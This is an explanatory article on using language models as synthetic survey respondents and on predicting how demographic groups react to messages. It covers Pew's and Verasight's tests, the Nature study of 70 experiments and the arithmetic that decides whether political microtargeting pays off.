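# Language models that predict how demographic groups react to messages, and their use in persuasion and microtargeting

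## How a language model answers for a group, and what microtargeting needs from it

A large language model is a program trained on vast amounts of text to continue whatever text a user gives it. If that text describes a person and then asks a survey question, the continuation is an answer such a person might give. Survey researchers, companies and political campaigns use this to test questions, advertisements and campaign messages on simulated people before showing them to real people. Each simulated person is a *synthetic respondent*, and *silicon sampling* means replacing a survey sample with many of them, built to match a population. Much of the appeal is the lower cost. In the talk *Valid Survey Response Simulations*, Gligorić puts the price of a four-week survey at $20,000.

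Campaigns hope to use language models to make polling cheaper and to choose which message to send to each group. A model could guide that choice if it could predict how renters and retirees, for example, would each react to a message. Whether a model can do this depends on what it predicts. Predicting a group's opinion, predicting how much a message changes it, and predicting how that change differs between groups are separate tasks, and a model may do one well and another poorly. Experiments on real people are needed to find out whether acting on the predictions changes more minds.

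### From description to answer

A *persona prompt* is a short text that tells the model whom to answer as. In *Random Silicon Sampling*, Sun, Lee and colleagues (2024) write these prompts from a group's statistics. For race, gender, age, ideology, party and a few habits such as churchgoing, they draw a value at random according to its share of the group, then describe the resulting person in the first person. Because they draw each trait separately, odd combinations can come up more often than in real life. Copying the traits of actual survey participants avoids this but requires their records. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) uses second-person descriptions and interview transcripts as well as first-person sketches.

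The tester then adds the question and its answer options and, to test a message, the message itself. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) describes how to simulate an A/B test. A/B testing is the usual way to compare two versions of an advertisement or web page, by showing each to a random part of the audience. In the simulation, the tester instructs the model to take on a person's characteristics, shows it a randomly assigned version, and records the response. The same synthetic respondent can also see the other version with no memory of the first, which is impossible for a human participant.

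A tester has to choose how to read a model's answer. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next *token* (a word or a piece of one) and then draws one, so the tester can use either the text or the probabilities. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compares eight methods. Some use the probabilities directly. For the 2016 US presidential vote, for example, the tester adds up the probabilities of "Don", "donald", "Tru" and other beginnings that point to Donald Trump. Many providers release probabilities for only the most likely tokens, twenty in OpenAI's case, so the tester may have no probability for a rare answer. Other methods force the model to pick one of the permitted options, or to write down a probability for each. The least restrictive methods let it answer in free text and then ask the same model to sort that text into one of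 the options.

The tester repeats all this over hundreds or thousands of personas and counts the answers. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) dispute this step's assumption that each reply is a random draw from the answers people of that description would give. They argue that models trained to follow instructions tend to repeat one answer for the same persona, so the spread of opinion among, say, young renters is lost. They propose asking the model once for the whole distribution, meaning the share of the population that would choose each option.

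A bigger simulated sample does not cure a wrong model. Hou and Wang (2026), in *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data*, split the expected squared error of a simulated average into two parts:

expected squared error = (variance of the answers ÷ number of answers) + (model's average − true average)²

Collecting more answers from a model reduces sampling error but not the model's own bias. In one worked example, the true share is 45% and the model's answers average 50%. A standard 95% confidence interval should contain the true figure 95 times in 100. Here it does so 81% of the time with 100 synthetic respondents and 11% of the time with 1,000, because the larger sample narrows the interval around the model's biased average.

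The last step is weighting. If the personas include too many old people, the tester counts each old persona for less until the mix matches the population. This corrects the mix but not the personas' answers. In another of Hou and Wang's examples, two groups each make up half the population, and 30% of the first and 70% of the second agree with a statement, so the true figure is 50%. A simulation with a 70:30 mix and answers of 40% and 80% gives 52%, which is close to the true figure. Correcting the mix moves the estimate to 60%, because having too many personas from the first group had offset the inflated agreement in both groups.

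Richer versions change either the description or the model. A *digital twin* is a persona based on one real person instead of a type of person. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, used an automated interviewer to hold two-hour interviews with 1,052 American adults and put the transcripts into the prompt. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) provides answers from more than 2,000 people to over 500 questions, which can be used to build their twins. *Fine-tuning* means training the model further, in this case on past surveys. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) pairs each group with the answers it gave, a link that ordinary training text rarely makes explicit. In a *simulated focus group*, several synthetic respondents discuss a product or message with one another.

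### Microtargeting, and where the data come from

*Microtargeting* means sending different messages to different narrow groups or individuals, chosen using data about them. *The Complexities of AI for Social Good* includes both singling out a person by home address or phone number and singling out everybody who shares a religion or a postcode. *Tailoring* means writing or rewriting a message to fit what the sender knows about its recipient. The terms are used loosely, and *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) describes microtargeting as a practice that involves tailoring. But a campaign that sends two finished leaflets to two mailing lists is targeting without tailoring, while a chatbot can tailor its messages to users it didn't select.

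US campaigns build their data on the voter file, the official record of registered voters. Reuters' *How political campaigns use your data in elections* describes how firms merge state and local files into a national database and add data from many other sources. The Markup's *How Political Campaigns Use Your Phone's Location to Target You* (2022) names the commercial data brokers Experian and Acxiom as two of the suppliers. The digital-rights group EFF says the data also includes petition signatures and information from the tracking systems behind online advertising. Tactical Tech's *Consumer Data* lists retailers, banks, credit agencies, media outlets and mobile networks among the sources of such data, which commercial advertisers also use. It also lists Spotify, which it says sells insights into listeners' moods. EPIC's *How much do political campaigns know about you?* (2023) estimates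 that a voter's profile can contain hundreds or even thousands of data points, some of which are guesses based on what the voter's friends read.

Reuters also reports that campaigns combine these records with opinion surveys to build models that predict people's views of a candidate or an issue. Such models predate synthetic respondents.

### Opinion, effect and difference in effect

A group's opinion is what its members think before they receive any message. For example, 40% of people under 30 might support a cap on rents. Pew Research Center's 2026 test of synthetic survey answers covered predictions of this kind of opinion.

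A *treatment effect* is the change that a message causes. Measuring one requires an experiment of the kind that *Social Science Moves In Silico* (Miller, 2025) describes, in which some people read the message, a control group does not, and the researcher compares their answers. The researcher assigns people to the groups at random so that the groups are otherwise alike. If 46% of the readers and 40% of the control group support the cap, the effect is the difference between the two percentages, or 6 *percentage points*. The *Nature* study of 70 experiments tested predictions of treatment effects. Persson and colleagues stress that a simulated experiment measures a message's effect on the model's answers, which may differ from its effect on people.

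The *difference in effect between groups* is how much more a message moves one group than another. If the rent message moves people under 30 by 6 points and pensioners by 2, the difference is 4 points.

A group's opinion is a poor guide to either of the other quantities. A group with 40% support may be open to a good argument or impossible to sway. The same distinction matters in medicine, where the patients at greatest risk are not always the ones a drug helps most. *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects* (Yadlowsky, 2021) therefore separates rules that rank people by risk from rules that rank them by expected benefit. An accurate overall average also doesn't guarantee an accurate comparison between groups. Hou and Wang imagine two groups of equal size, at 30% and 70%, and a model that puts both at 50%. The model gets the overall average right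 but misses the 40-point gap.

### What targeting adds

Suppose the young and the old each make up half of an audience, and a campaign has two messages with these true effects, in percentage points:

| | Young | Old | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message A | 2 | 4 | 3.0 |
| Message B | 3 | 1 | 2.0 |

If everyone must get the same message, the campaign should send A, and it gains 3.0 points. If it sends B to the young and A to the old, it gains 3.5. Targeting adds 0.5. The general formula takes the weighted average over groups of the best message's effect in each group, and subtracts the effect of the best single message for everyone:

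gain from targeting = Σ<sub>g</sub> w<sub>g</sub> · max<sub>m</sub> e<sub>gm</sub> − max<sub>m</sub> Σ<sub>g</sub> w<sub>g</sub> · e<sub>gm</sub>

Here w<sub>g</sub> is group g's share of the audience, e<sub>gm</sub> is the effect of message m in group g, and "max" is the largest value among the messages. In the example, this gives (½ × 3 + ½ × 4) − 3.0 = 0.5. Shchetkina and Berman (2024), in *When Is Heterogeneity Actionable for Personalization?*, use the same subtraction for individual customers, and *Can the potential benefit of individualizing treatment be assessed* (2022) uses it for patients.

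A vendor who compares targeting with sending nothing can advertise a gain of 3.5 points, even though 3.0 of them were available without data on anyone. A fair experiment uses a stricter baseline. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, for example, compares messages fitted to a person's real attributes with messages fitted to the wrong ones and with the best untargeted message.

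Even if the campaign knew exactly how many people in each group already supported its policy, say 40% of the young and 60% of the old, it could not tell who should get B. Those percentages would be the same if the effects on young and old were swapped. If it also knew the overall effects, 3.0 points for A and 2.0 for B, it could only work out that A is the better message to send to everyone. To choose a message for each group, it needs to know how the effects differ between groups. Here, A moves the old by 2 points more than the young, and B moves them by 2 points less. Combined with the overall effects, these differences give every number in the table, and so show which message to send to each group.

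A campaign can lose more from wrong predictions than it gains from right ones. If it mixes up the groups and sends A to the young and B to the old, it gains 1.5 points, half of what it would gain without targeting. Suppose a tool has the same chance p of picking the better message in each group. The expected gain is 1.5 + 2p points, which equals the 3.0 points gained without targeting when p is 0.75. With these effects, a tool that is right two times out of three leaves the campaign worse off than no tool, even before counting the cost of the data.

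Targeting also requires that the best message differ between groups, not just that the groups react differently. Suppose A moved the young by 3.5 points instead of 2. A would still work better on the old than on the young, and B better on the young than on the old, but A would now be the best message for both groups, so targeting would add nothing. In Shchetkina and Berman's model, the gain from targeting grows when people vary widely in their reactions to the same message, when the people who respond well to one message are not those who respond well to another, and when the messages are about equally good on average. The last condition is a problem for a campaign that tests dozens of messages to find an outstanding one, because targeting adds little when one message is clearly best.

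### Correlation and error

Tests of these tools often use two measures. *Correlation* runs from −1 to 1 and shows how closely predicted and real values rise and fall together, whatever their size. *Root-mean-square error* is the square root of the average squared error. It gives a typical size of error, but counts large misses more heavily because the errors are squared.

Neither correlation nor root-mean-square error measures whether a sender would choose the right message. A model that predicts exactly double the true effect for each group and message in the table has a perfect correlation of 1 with the truth and a poor root-mean-square error of 2.7 points. It still picks the right message for both groups, because doubling doesn't change the order of the effects. Another model predicts the effects on the old exactly and misses those on the young by only 0.6 points, predicting 2.6 for A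 and 2.4 for B. Its correlation is 0.93 and its root-mean-square error is 0.4 points, but a campaign that followed it would send A to everyone and gain nothing from targeting.

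## Pew's 2026 test of synthetic survey answers

Silicon sampling started with a test on American voters. For *Out of One, Many* (2023), Argyle, Busby and colleagues wrote short first-person descriptions of real respondents to the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, based on each person's background. They gave these to GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, and measured how likely it was to continue each one with a vote for a given presidential candidate. The model's average probability of a vote for Mitt Romney in 2012 was 39.1%, compared with 40.4% among the respondents. For Donald Trump, the figures were 43.2% and 47.7% in 2016, and 47.2% and 41.2% in 2020. The error was largest for 2020, the only one of the three elections whose results GPT-3 could not have seen, because its training text ended before the vote.

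Later tests were less encouraging. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues compared nine models with 60 demographic groups on about 1,500 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. The models matched some groups better than others, and they matched people over 65 and widowed people poorly. Telling a model which group to answer as improved the match somewhat, but differences between groups remained. One model that OpenAI had trained on human feedback put approval of Joe Biden above 99%. In *Synthetic replacements for human survey data* (2024), Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues asked ChatGPT to play respondents from the 2016 and 2020 election studies and rate how warmly they felt towards 11 social and political groups. The average ratings were close to the real ones, but they varied too little between personas. Small changes in wording shifted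 the results, and the same prompt gave significantly different answers over three months.

### What Pew found

On 30 September 2026 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, published *Silicon Samples and Synthetic Surveys* by Chapekis, Lau and colleagues (2026), which tested whether digital twins' answers could duplicate the results of high-quality opinion polls. Pew created the twins by giving profile information to more than one language model. Some questions were about topical matters, and others measured how certain respondents were or how much they knew.

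The twins estimated public opinion poorly and were especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. The chapter *AI survey samples poorly replicate human public opinion* adds that synthetic respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

Uneven errors distort comparisons between groups more than even ones do. If a model overstated support for a policy by five points in every group, the gaps between groups would still be right, but if it is accurate for Democrats and far off for Republicans, its estimate of the gap between them is off by as much as its Republican estimate.

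Pew had expected some of this. In a question-and-answer page from May 2026, it summarised earlier studies, including its own experiments, which found that AI estimates tend to stereotype groups, represent Republican views less well than Democratic ones, and understate disagreement. Stereotyping and understated disagreement often go together. Suppose 60% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats support a policy, but a simulation estimates 95% and 5%. The gap between the parties has grown from 20 points to 90, while the disagreement within each party has almost disappeared.

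### Familiar questions, new questions and larger samples

Verasight, a company that sells survey data from human respondents, has run several similar tests. The first, *Your Polls On ChatGPT* (Morris, 2025), compared 1,500 generated answers with 1,500 real ones, weighted the same way. The average error ranged from 4 to 23 percentage points, depending on the model. Even the best model overstated disapproval of Trump. It also almost never answered "don't know", which about 3% of people chose, according to the extract in FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025). The average error was about 8 points for the main demographic groups, and it reached 15 points for Black respondents on disapproval of Trump.

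The best of the five OpenAI models in that test was GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model. Verasight then tried the newer o3 and GPT-5, which did worse. In a second report, *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research*, Verasight gave GPT-5 time to reason and added each voter's turnout record and a piece of information about their attitudes. None of this reliably improved accuracy, and one estimate of attitudes to immigration was off by 11.3 points. A later test on 2,000 adults, reported in *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* (Morris and Leff, 2026), used questions that other researchers had sent in. The synthetic samples failed on both political and non-political questions, and their accuracy varied by question type.

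Better models may still help. *SimBench*, which Hu, Baumann and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, combines 20 datasets of human answers and choices into one benchmark. A score of 100 means a perfect match with the human distribution, and 0 means no better than assuming that every answer is equally common. The best model scored 40.8. Scores rose steadily with model size, but extra reasoning time before answering did not improve them, which fits Verasight's experience with GPT-5. Models did worst when they had to simulate a specific demographic group.

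For *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Verasight set out to build the strongest synthetic poll it could. The twins missed by only 2.1 points on Trump approval, but by up to 12.8 on newer questions. This is probably because people have written a great deal about Trump and a respondent's party largely predicts their opinion of him, while neither is true of a policy that came up last month. But campaigns and companies have the most use for simulated polls on newer questions, since plenty of real polls already cover presidential approval. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* concludes that they did not.

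The accurate overall figure for Trump approval does not mean that the figures for groups are accurate. Verasight's errors for party groups ranged from 10.4 to 13.8 points, and the simulated answers were too close to an even split. If a simulation underestimates approval among Republicans and overestimates it among Democrats, the two errors can cancel out in the total.

Verasight also increased the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000, but the average error fell only from 6.8 points to 6.7. If the error had been due to chance, a sample ten times as large would have divided it by the square root of ten, to about 2.2 points. Nearly all of it must therefore have come from the model's bias, which in Hou and Wang's formula does not shrink as the sample grows.

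A model can carry the same bias from one run to the next, so agreement between two synthetic polls is weak evidence that either is right. Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr repeated a survey on plant-based meat in three weekly waves, with human samples and with 21 synthetic datasets from ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. *Consistently Wrong*, a 2026 post on the research blog CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, reports that the synthetic samples could become surprisingly good at reproducing their own results over time without becoming equally good at reproducing people's answers. If a vendor shows that a tool gives the same result every week, a buyer could mistake that stability for accuracy.

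### Rare groups and the order of facts

Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026) found that synthetic respondents were substantially less accurate for less common groups, such as Black Republicans. This is to be expected from a program that learns from text. Being Black and being Republican usually go with different political views, and the training text has relatively few examples of people who are both, so the model has little basis for deciding how much weight to give each fact. Synthetic respondents cost no more to create for a rare group than for a common one, and an essay from Harvard's Ash Center lists the ability to generate more data from populations too small to measure robustly among their advantages. The drop in accuracy makes them less useful for this purpose, because pollsters would be relying on the model for the groups it predicts least well.

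Errors for small groups are hard to measure because the human figures are themselves uncertain. A group that makes up 1% of a 1,500-person survey has 15 members in it. If their opinions are evenly divided, the survey's own estimate has a 95% margin of error of about 25 points, so a large mismatch could come from the survey or the model. The errors of up to 30 points that Verasight's first report found in its smallest groups could therefore partly reflect sampling error. This is much less of a problem for Black respondents as a whole. About an eighth of American adults are Black, so a sample of that size would include nearly 190 Black respondents and have a margin of about 7 points for them, which is too small to explain an error of 15 points.

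Kennedy and colleagues also changed the order of the facts they gave a model about each respondent, without changing the facts or their wording. This could shift the estimates for the whole population by ten points or more. Testers have no theoretical basis for deciding whether age should come before party, and either order looks reasonable. A tester could try several orders and keep the one that best matches a recent poll, but that match would be weak evidence of accuracy because the tester chose the order to produce it. Anyone judging a tool should ask for its results under several orders and wordings, and treat the spread as part of its error.

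Changes to the model add to the problem, as Bisbee and colleagues found when their results shifted over three months. In *AI-generated survey data*, a researcher's guide to the literature, Sleegers advises against using models that only the provider can inspect for work that others should be able to reproduce, because undisclosed updates can change results substantially. Sleegers also warns that strong results on US elections do not carry over to other subjects.

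### Why some tests find exaggerated gaps and others shrunken ones

Pew's synthetic respondents exaggerated differences between groups, while Verasight's twins pulled party groups towards an even split. The way a tester turns a model's probabilities into answers may partly explain this. Suppose a tester describes personas only by age and asks two yes-or-no questions, and the true gap between the young and the old is 20 points on each.

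| Share answering yes | Truth | One likeliest answer | Average of hedged probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1, young | 60% | 100% | 55% |
| Question 1, old | 40% | 0% | 45% |
| *Gap* | *20 points* | *100 points* | *10 points* |
| Question 2, young | 90% | 100% | 70% |
| Question 2, old | 70% | 100% | 60% |
| *Gap* | *20 points* | *0 points* | *10 points* |

In the third column, the model's probabilities match the true shares, but the tester records only the most likely answer for each persona. On the first question, "yes" is more likely for the young and "no" for the old, so a modest difference becomes one in which all the young say "yes" and all the old say "no". On the second question, "yes" is more likely for both groups, so the gap disappears and everyone appears to agree. In the last column, the tester averages the probabilities instead. This would reproduce the true shares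 if the probabilities were right, but each one lies halfway between the true share and 50%, so every gap shrinks by half.

Real personas have more traits than age, so a whole group seldom ends up at 0% or 100%. But each persona still gets only one answer, and this can happen even when the tester draws answers at random. Jang and colleagues argue that models trained to follow instructions repeat one answer for the same persona, which has nearly the same effect as taking the likeliest one. *SimBench* offers some support, finding that training models to follow instructions improved their predictions on questions where people mostly agree and worsened them on questions where people are divided. A simulation that gives everyone the majority's answer would show this pattern, because it would be 10 points off when 90% of people agree and 45 points off when 55% do.

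The earlier studies differ in what they counted. Argyle and colleagues averaged probabilities, and their totals were within about 6 points of the respondents' own. Santurkar and colleagues also used probabilities, but found that one model assigned nearly all the probability to approval of Biden, so averaging does not help when the probabilities themselves are extreme. Bisbee and colleagues, and Verasight in its first report, used the model's written answers. Pew's combination of exaggerated gaps and near-universal answers looks like the third column of the table, and Verasight's twins look like the last one. These resemblances do not prove which method was used, because a model that misrepresents a group's views could produce either pattern under any method of counting.

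*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, December 2026) provides evidence that beliefs matter too. Ratto used persona prompts to test three leading models against ten American and Canadian surveys on seven subjects, from health and crime to technology and values. The models compressed differences between groups on some subjects and exaggerated them on others. They erased differences in access to services and other lived experience, but sharpened differences by education, sex and race or ethnicity on other questions. Different models sometimes distorted the same group in different ways on the same question, which the method of counting alone would not easily explain. Each model seems to have learned its own picture of who differs from whom, perhaps because people write more about how groups disagree than about, say, how long they wait to see a doctor.

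Ratto also compared the models with a baseline that gives every group the survey's average answer. The models' answers for specific groups were less accurate than this baseline. For example, if two equally large groups are at 45% and 55%, the average of 50% misses each by 5 points. A model that shrinks the gap and predicts 48% and 52% misses each by only 3, so it is still more accurate than the average. A model that triples the gap and predicts 35% and 65% misses each by 10. If a model has the overall level right and the groups in the right order, it is less accurate than the average only when it more than doubles the gap. Understating group differences therefore can't explain Ratto's result. The models must have severely exaggerated some gaps, reversed others, or missed the overall level.

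The comparison favours the national average in one respect, because finding that average requires a real survey. But a campaign with a recent national poll already has it. On Ratto's figures, the campaign would estimate each group's opinion more accurately by assuming that the group holds the national view than by asking a model. Across all questions, the models were least accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities.

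Pipeline Mag's *Synthetic Users Match the Headline and Get the Segments Wrong* (2026) describes two further tests that illustrate both kinds of distortion. The article is AI-generated, so it is a weaker source than the studies themselves. In the first test, the Nielsen Norman Group, a consultancy on software design, asked 604 professionals and 120 synthetic respondents what terms they use for their field. The professionals used more than 50 labels, and the synthetic respondents used about a dozen. About 70% of the professionals and 84% of the synthetic respondents chose terms built on "UX", short for user experience. Among product managers, 44% of the real ones and 93% of the synthetic ones did. Real product managers were thus 26 points below the overall figure, while synthetic ones were 9 points above it. The simulation reversed the direction of the difference, though Pipeline Mag presents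 the difference as having shrunk.

In the second test, Chen, Zhu and Zheng compared four models with two large surveys, the American General Social Survey and the World Values Survey. On attitudes linked to identity, the models inflated gaps between groups by a factor of two to four. The real gaps can be small. For example, the share of Americans with "a great deal" of confidence in banks ranges only from 13% to 24% across political categories. One model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, picked the wrong group as the most favourable in 50% of comparisons on the American survey and 72% on the international one. A random guess would be wrong 50% of the time with two groups and 75% of the time with four.

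### Interests, and the case for the defence

Both Pew and Verasight survey real people, and both have a stake in concluding that such surveys can't be replaced. Verasight sells them. Pew doesn't sell synthetic data or use it in its results, and *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work* (Deane 2026), published two days before Pew's test, states the principle: "Real people, not machines, answer our surveys." Pew holds that polling means asking people for their views, so it would object even to a model that imitated them perfectly. These commitments are a reason to read Pew's verdict with some care, though studies by Ratto and by Kennedy and colleagues, which have no polling business behind them, reach similar conclusions about groups.

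Defenders reply that a simulation can be useful without matching every percentage, because it often gets the direction and the ranking right. Research Live's *Synthetic surveys comparable to traditional research, finds study* reports a British comparison of people's answers with those simulated by the company Electric Twin, on questions about personal finances, shopping habits, social media use and support for Ukraine. Michael Muthukrishna, a professor at the London School of Economics, said the simulated answers fell within the same range as real people's on most of the questions. A dissertation at the same university, *Synthetic Participants in Behavioural Scientific Research*, compared 600 people in the United States and Egypt with 18 synthetic datasets. The synthetic data matched the overall pattern of approval, but results for single questions were mixed and the match with individual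 people was limited. Even the Nielsen Norman Group's synthetic respondents agreed with real ones on the most popular kind of label.

The defence is strongest when a user wants to know which of several answers is most common in the whole population. A company that only has to drop the least popular of five product names can tolerate an error of 8 points if the names differ widely in popularity. The defence is much weaker for comparisons between groups. Ratto found that models rarely reproduce which groups differ most, and Chen and colleagues' results on the most favourable group concern ranking, not exact percentages. A campaign that used such a ranking to decide which voters to contact could contact the wrong ones first.

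How many people it takes to check a gap between groups depends on the size of the gap. Pipeline Mag recommends checking any gap on a small human sample, which it says "needn't be large". With 100 people split evenly between two groups, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 20 points. That sample could show that a simulated gap of 60 points is wrong if the true gap is 10, but it couldn't distinguish a true gap of 10 points from none at all. A tester would need about 770 people in each group to bring the margin down to 5 points. Researchers can use the same human answers to correct the synthetic ones, but a tester who has done more than 1,500 interviews has already paid for a full-sized survey.

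## The Nature study of 70 experiments on what messages do

In July 2026 *Nature* published a study by Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues on whether a language model can predict the results of social science experiments. It covers 70 survey experiments on nationally representative American samples, with 469 treatment effects and 119,330 participants. The original researchers had preregistered all 70, recording their plans in advance, which makes it harder to report only the comparisons that came out well. The model was GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

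### From simulated answers to a predicted effect

For each experiment, the researchers gave GPT-4 a description of a hypothetical American, the message that one group of participants had seen, and the survey question that followed. GPT-4 then estimated how that person would answer. The researchers repeated this for a representative sample of descriptions and for the experiment's different conditions. From the differences in simulated answers between conditions, they calculated a predicted treatment effect, which they could compare with the effect in the real experiment.

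Suppose an experiment tests a message in favour of a cap on rents, and these are the shares who support the cap:

| | Real participants | Simulation | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the message | 40% | 55% | +15 points |
| With the message | 46% | 67% | +21 points |
| *Effect* | *6 points* | *12 points* | *+6 points* |

As an opinion poll, this simulation is useless. But most of its bias drops out in the subtraction:

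predicted effect = true effect + (bias with the message − bias without it)

If the bias were the same in both conditions, the predicted effect would be exactly right, however wrong the predicted opinions were. So a model can do badly on a test like Pew's and still predict effects. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, suggest another reason why effects may be easier to predict. Predicting a population's opinions requires an accurate picture of that population, including traits that no persona prompt mentions. In an experiment, a text causes the change, and the model is given that text.

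The biases are not guaranteed to cancel. Persson and colleagues treat a model's answers as a *surrogate*, an outcome that is easy to measure and stands in for the one that matters. In medicine, some drugs have improved a surrogate, such as a blood test result, without preventing the disease. Predicting opinions accurately also doesn't ensure that a model will predict effects accurately. In simulations of climate-psychology interventions, a model did not necessarily predict the effects best for the countries and groups whose answers it seemed to capture well.

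### How well the predictions matched

GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the measured effects. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) reanalyses the archive that the *Nature* team released and reports a correlation of 0.81 across 156 comparisons about which the original experimenters had stated a hypothesis. If predictions and effects have roughly bell-shaped distributions, a correlation of r means that the model has a ½ + arcsin(r)/π chance of putting two randomly chosen effects in the right order. For 0.81 this is 80%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

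Many people know the study from its 2024 draft, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues. The draft used 476 effects and 105,165 participants, reported a correlation of 0.85, and described GPT-4 as equal to or better than human forecasters. The published comparison is more modest, with GPT-4 about as accurate as the combined forecasts of many people. That is still a demanding standard, because combining forecasts partly cancels individual errors.

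Bickley, of the Queensland University of Technology's economics school, points out that combining GPT-4's predictions with the human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone. Combining forecasts helps when the forecasters make different mistakes. If their errors are equally large and unrelated, averaging the two forecasts cuts the typical error by about 29%, and the gain is smaller the more correlated the errors are.

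A model might appear to predict an experiment's results because its training data included them. The researchers therefore looked separately at studies that were not yet public when GPT-4's training data ended. The correlation remained high for these, which is the paper's strongest evidence that GPT-4 was predicting results rather than recalling them. The correlation also remained high for prominent open-weight models, which anyone can download, so other researchers can repeat those tests even if OpenAI changes or withdraws GPT-4.

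The same check is harder to run on a newer model, because its training data may include more of the literature. Shao and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5.5, an Anthropic model, about one of the two published experiments they were testing it on, and it recognised the experiment in all 20 attempts. In their formal recall test it never reproduced the figure at the centre of the published message, so a model that recognises a study may not be able to recall its details. A buyer should still give more weight to predictions of experiments that finished after the model's training data ended.

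Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) found a similar result in a smaller test, *Can large language models help predict results*. They asked GPT-4 to forecast the results of one large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. Its forecasts correlated at 0.89 with the measured effects, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts and 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5. Because all the effects came from a single study, this is much weaker evidence than the 70 experiments provide.

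Zhu and colleagues used GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, to simulate three foreign-policy experiments. One presented the same choice as lives saved or lives lost, another varied the number of deaths in a military incident and asked respondents whether it was intentional, and the third credited the same proposal to different sides. When people decided alone, the simulation matched the human result in all three. The researchers also had synthetic respondents deliberate as equals or advise a leader, and the effects went in the right direction in five of six comparisons. Predicting the direction of these effects was a fairly easy test, because earlier work had found that prominent experiments of this kind gave stable results in different countries.

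### Effects about twice too large

GPT-4 systematically overestimated the effects, by a factor of about two according to Bickley. The reason is less clear, but one plausible explanation is that a model processes every word of a message, while many survey participants skim it.

The overestimate matters to anyone deciding whether a message is worth paying for. Suppose a campaign can show a message to 100,000 people for $50,000. If the model predicts that the message will raise support by 4 percentage points, the campaign expects to pay $12.50 for each additional supporter, but it will pay $25 if the true effect is 2 points.

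If a message moves people by 3 points, a prediction of 6 is as far off as a prediction of zero. Shao and colleagues found that GPT-4's raw predictions for the archive had a mean squared error only 10% lower than a forecast of zero for every comparison. When they rescaled the predictions for each study by a factor estimated from the other studies, the reduction in error rose to 66%, so most of the problem was the scale of the predictions and not their ordering.

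The study also used a common test of whether a simulated effect and a human one are close enough to count as equivalent. They pass if the 90% interval for the difference between them lies within a fixed margin, which in this study was 0.20 standard deviations of people's answers.

| Forecast | Comparisons passed, of 156 |
|---|---|
| Zero effect every time | 72 |
| GPT-4, raw | 58 |
| GPT-4, rescaled | 76 |

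Predicting zero effect every time gave more accurate effect sizes than GPT-4's raw predictions, because most messages in survey experiments have small effects. Of GPT-4's 58 passes, 42 were on comparisons where a prediction of zero also passed. A vendor could therefore advertise dozens of "validated" predictions that a tool with no information about the messages would have matched. The other 16 passes are better evidence that GPT-4's predictions depended on the content of the messages, because a simulation with equally noisy predictions that ignored the content would have produced only about 1.6 such passes.

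The same baseline of predicting zero effect is useful when a vendor claims to predict which messages "work", meaning that they have a statistically significant effect. The baseline matched the human results on significance in 93 of the 156 comparisons. GPT-4 matched them in 91 or 110, depending on how the researchers calculated the uncertainty of its predictions. Overestimating effects makes false positives more likely, and Cui, Li and Zhou (2025) found many simulated effects that were significant where the original human effects were not.

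Halving a model's predictions does not always correct them. Shao and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 on two experiments that told people how many others supported action on climate change, one with 4,003 American participants and the other with 3,361 participants in 11 countries. In their planned tests, the researchers found no overestimate of the message's effect on people's intentions. On an index of six questions about what other people believe or do, real participants' answers moved by 0.351 standard deviations and the simulated ones by only 0.065. Halving that prediction because GPT-4's had been too high would have turned a fivefold underestimate into a tenfold one. The correction factor has to come from comparing the same model's predictions with human results on a similar kind of question.

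### Many messages with one aim

The 70 experiments cover different topics, and people are much easier to influence on some than on others. A model can get part of its correlation by predicting which experiments will produce large effects. That doesn't help a campaign that has already chosen its topic and has to choose between messages that all argue for the same thing.

*Megastudies* resemble the campaign's problem more closely. A megastudy is a very large experiment that tests many interventions at once, usually on the same outcome. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues assembled a second archive of 15 megastudies with 606 effects, an average of about 40 each. Correlations were lower in this archive than in the main one.

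The correlation between predicted and true effects should fall somewhat when the messages are more alike. If the model's errors stay the same size but the true effects are half as spread out, a correlation of 0.81 falls to 0.57, and the share of pairs in the right order falls from 80% to 69%. These figures illustrate the mechanism and are not the study's results. Megastudies may also be harder to predict for other reasons.

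On the megastudies, pooled expert forecasts were at best about as accurate as the model's. A model is therefore a reasonable and much faster substitute for asking campaign staff which of 40 messages will work best. If a campaign can afford to test messages on real people, the model is more useful for narrowing the 40 down to ten. The *Nature* team examined this kind of selection, pilot testing, and finding published effects that need replication. It also surveyed 460 social scientists about likely uses and risks.

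### Effects within groups and differences between them

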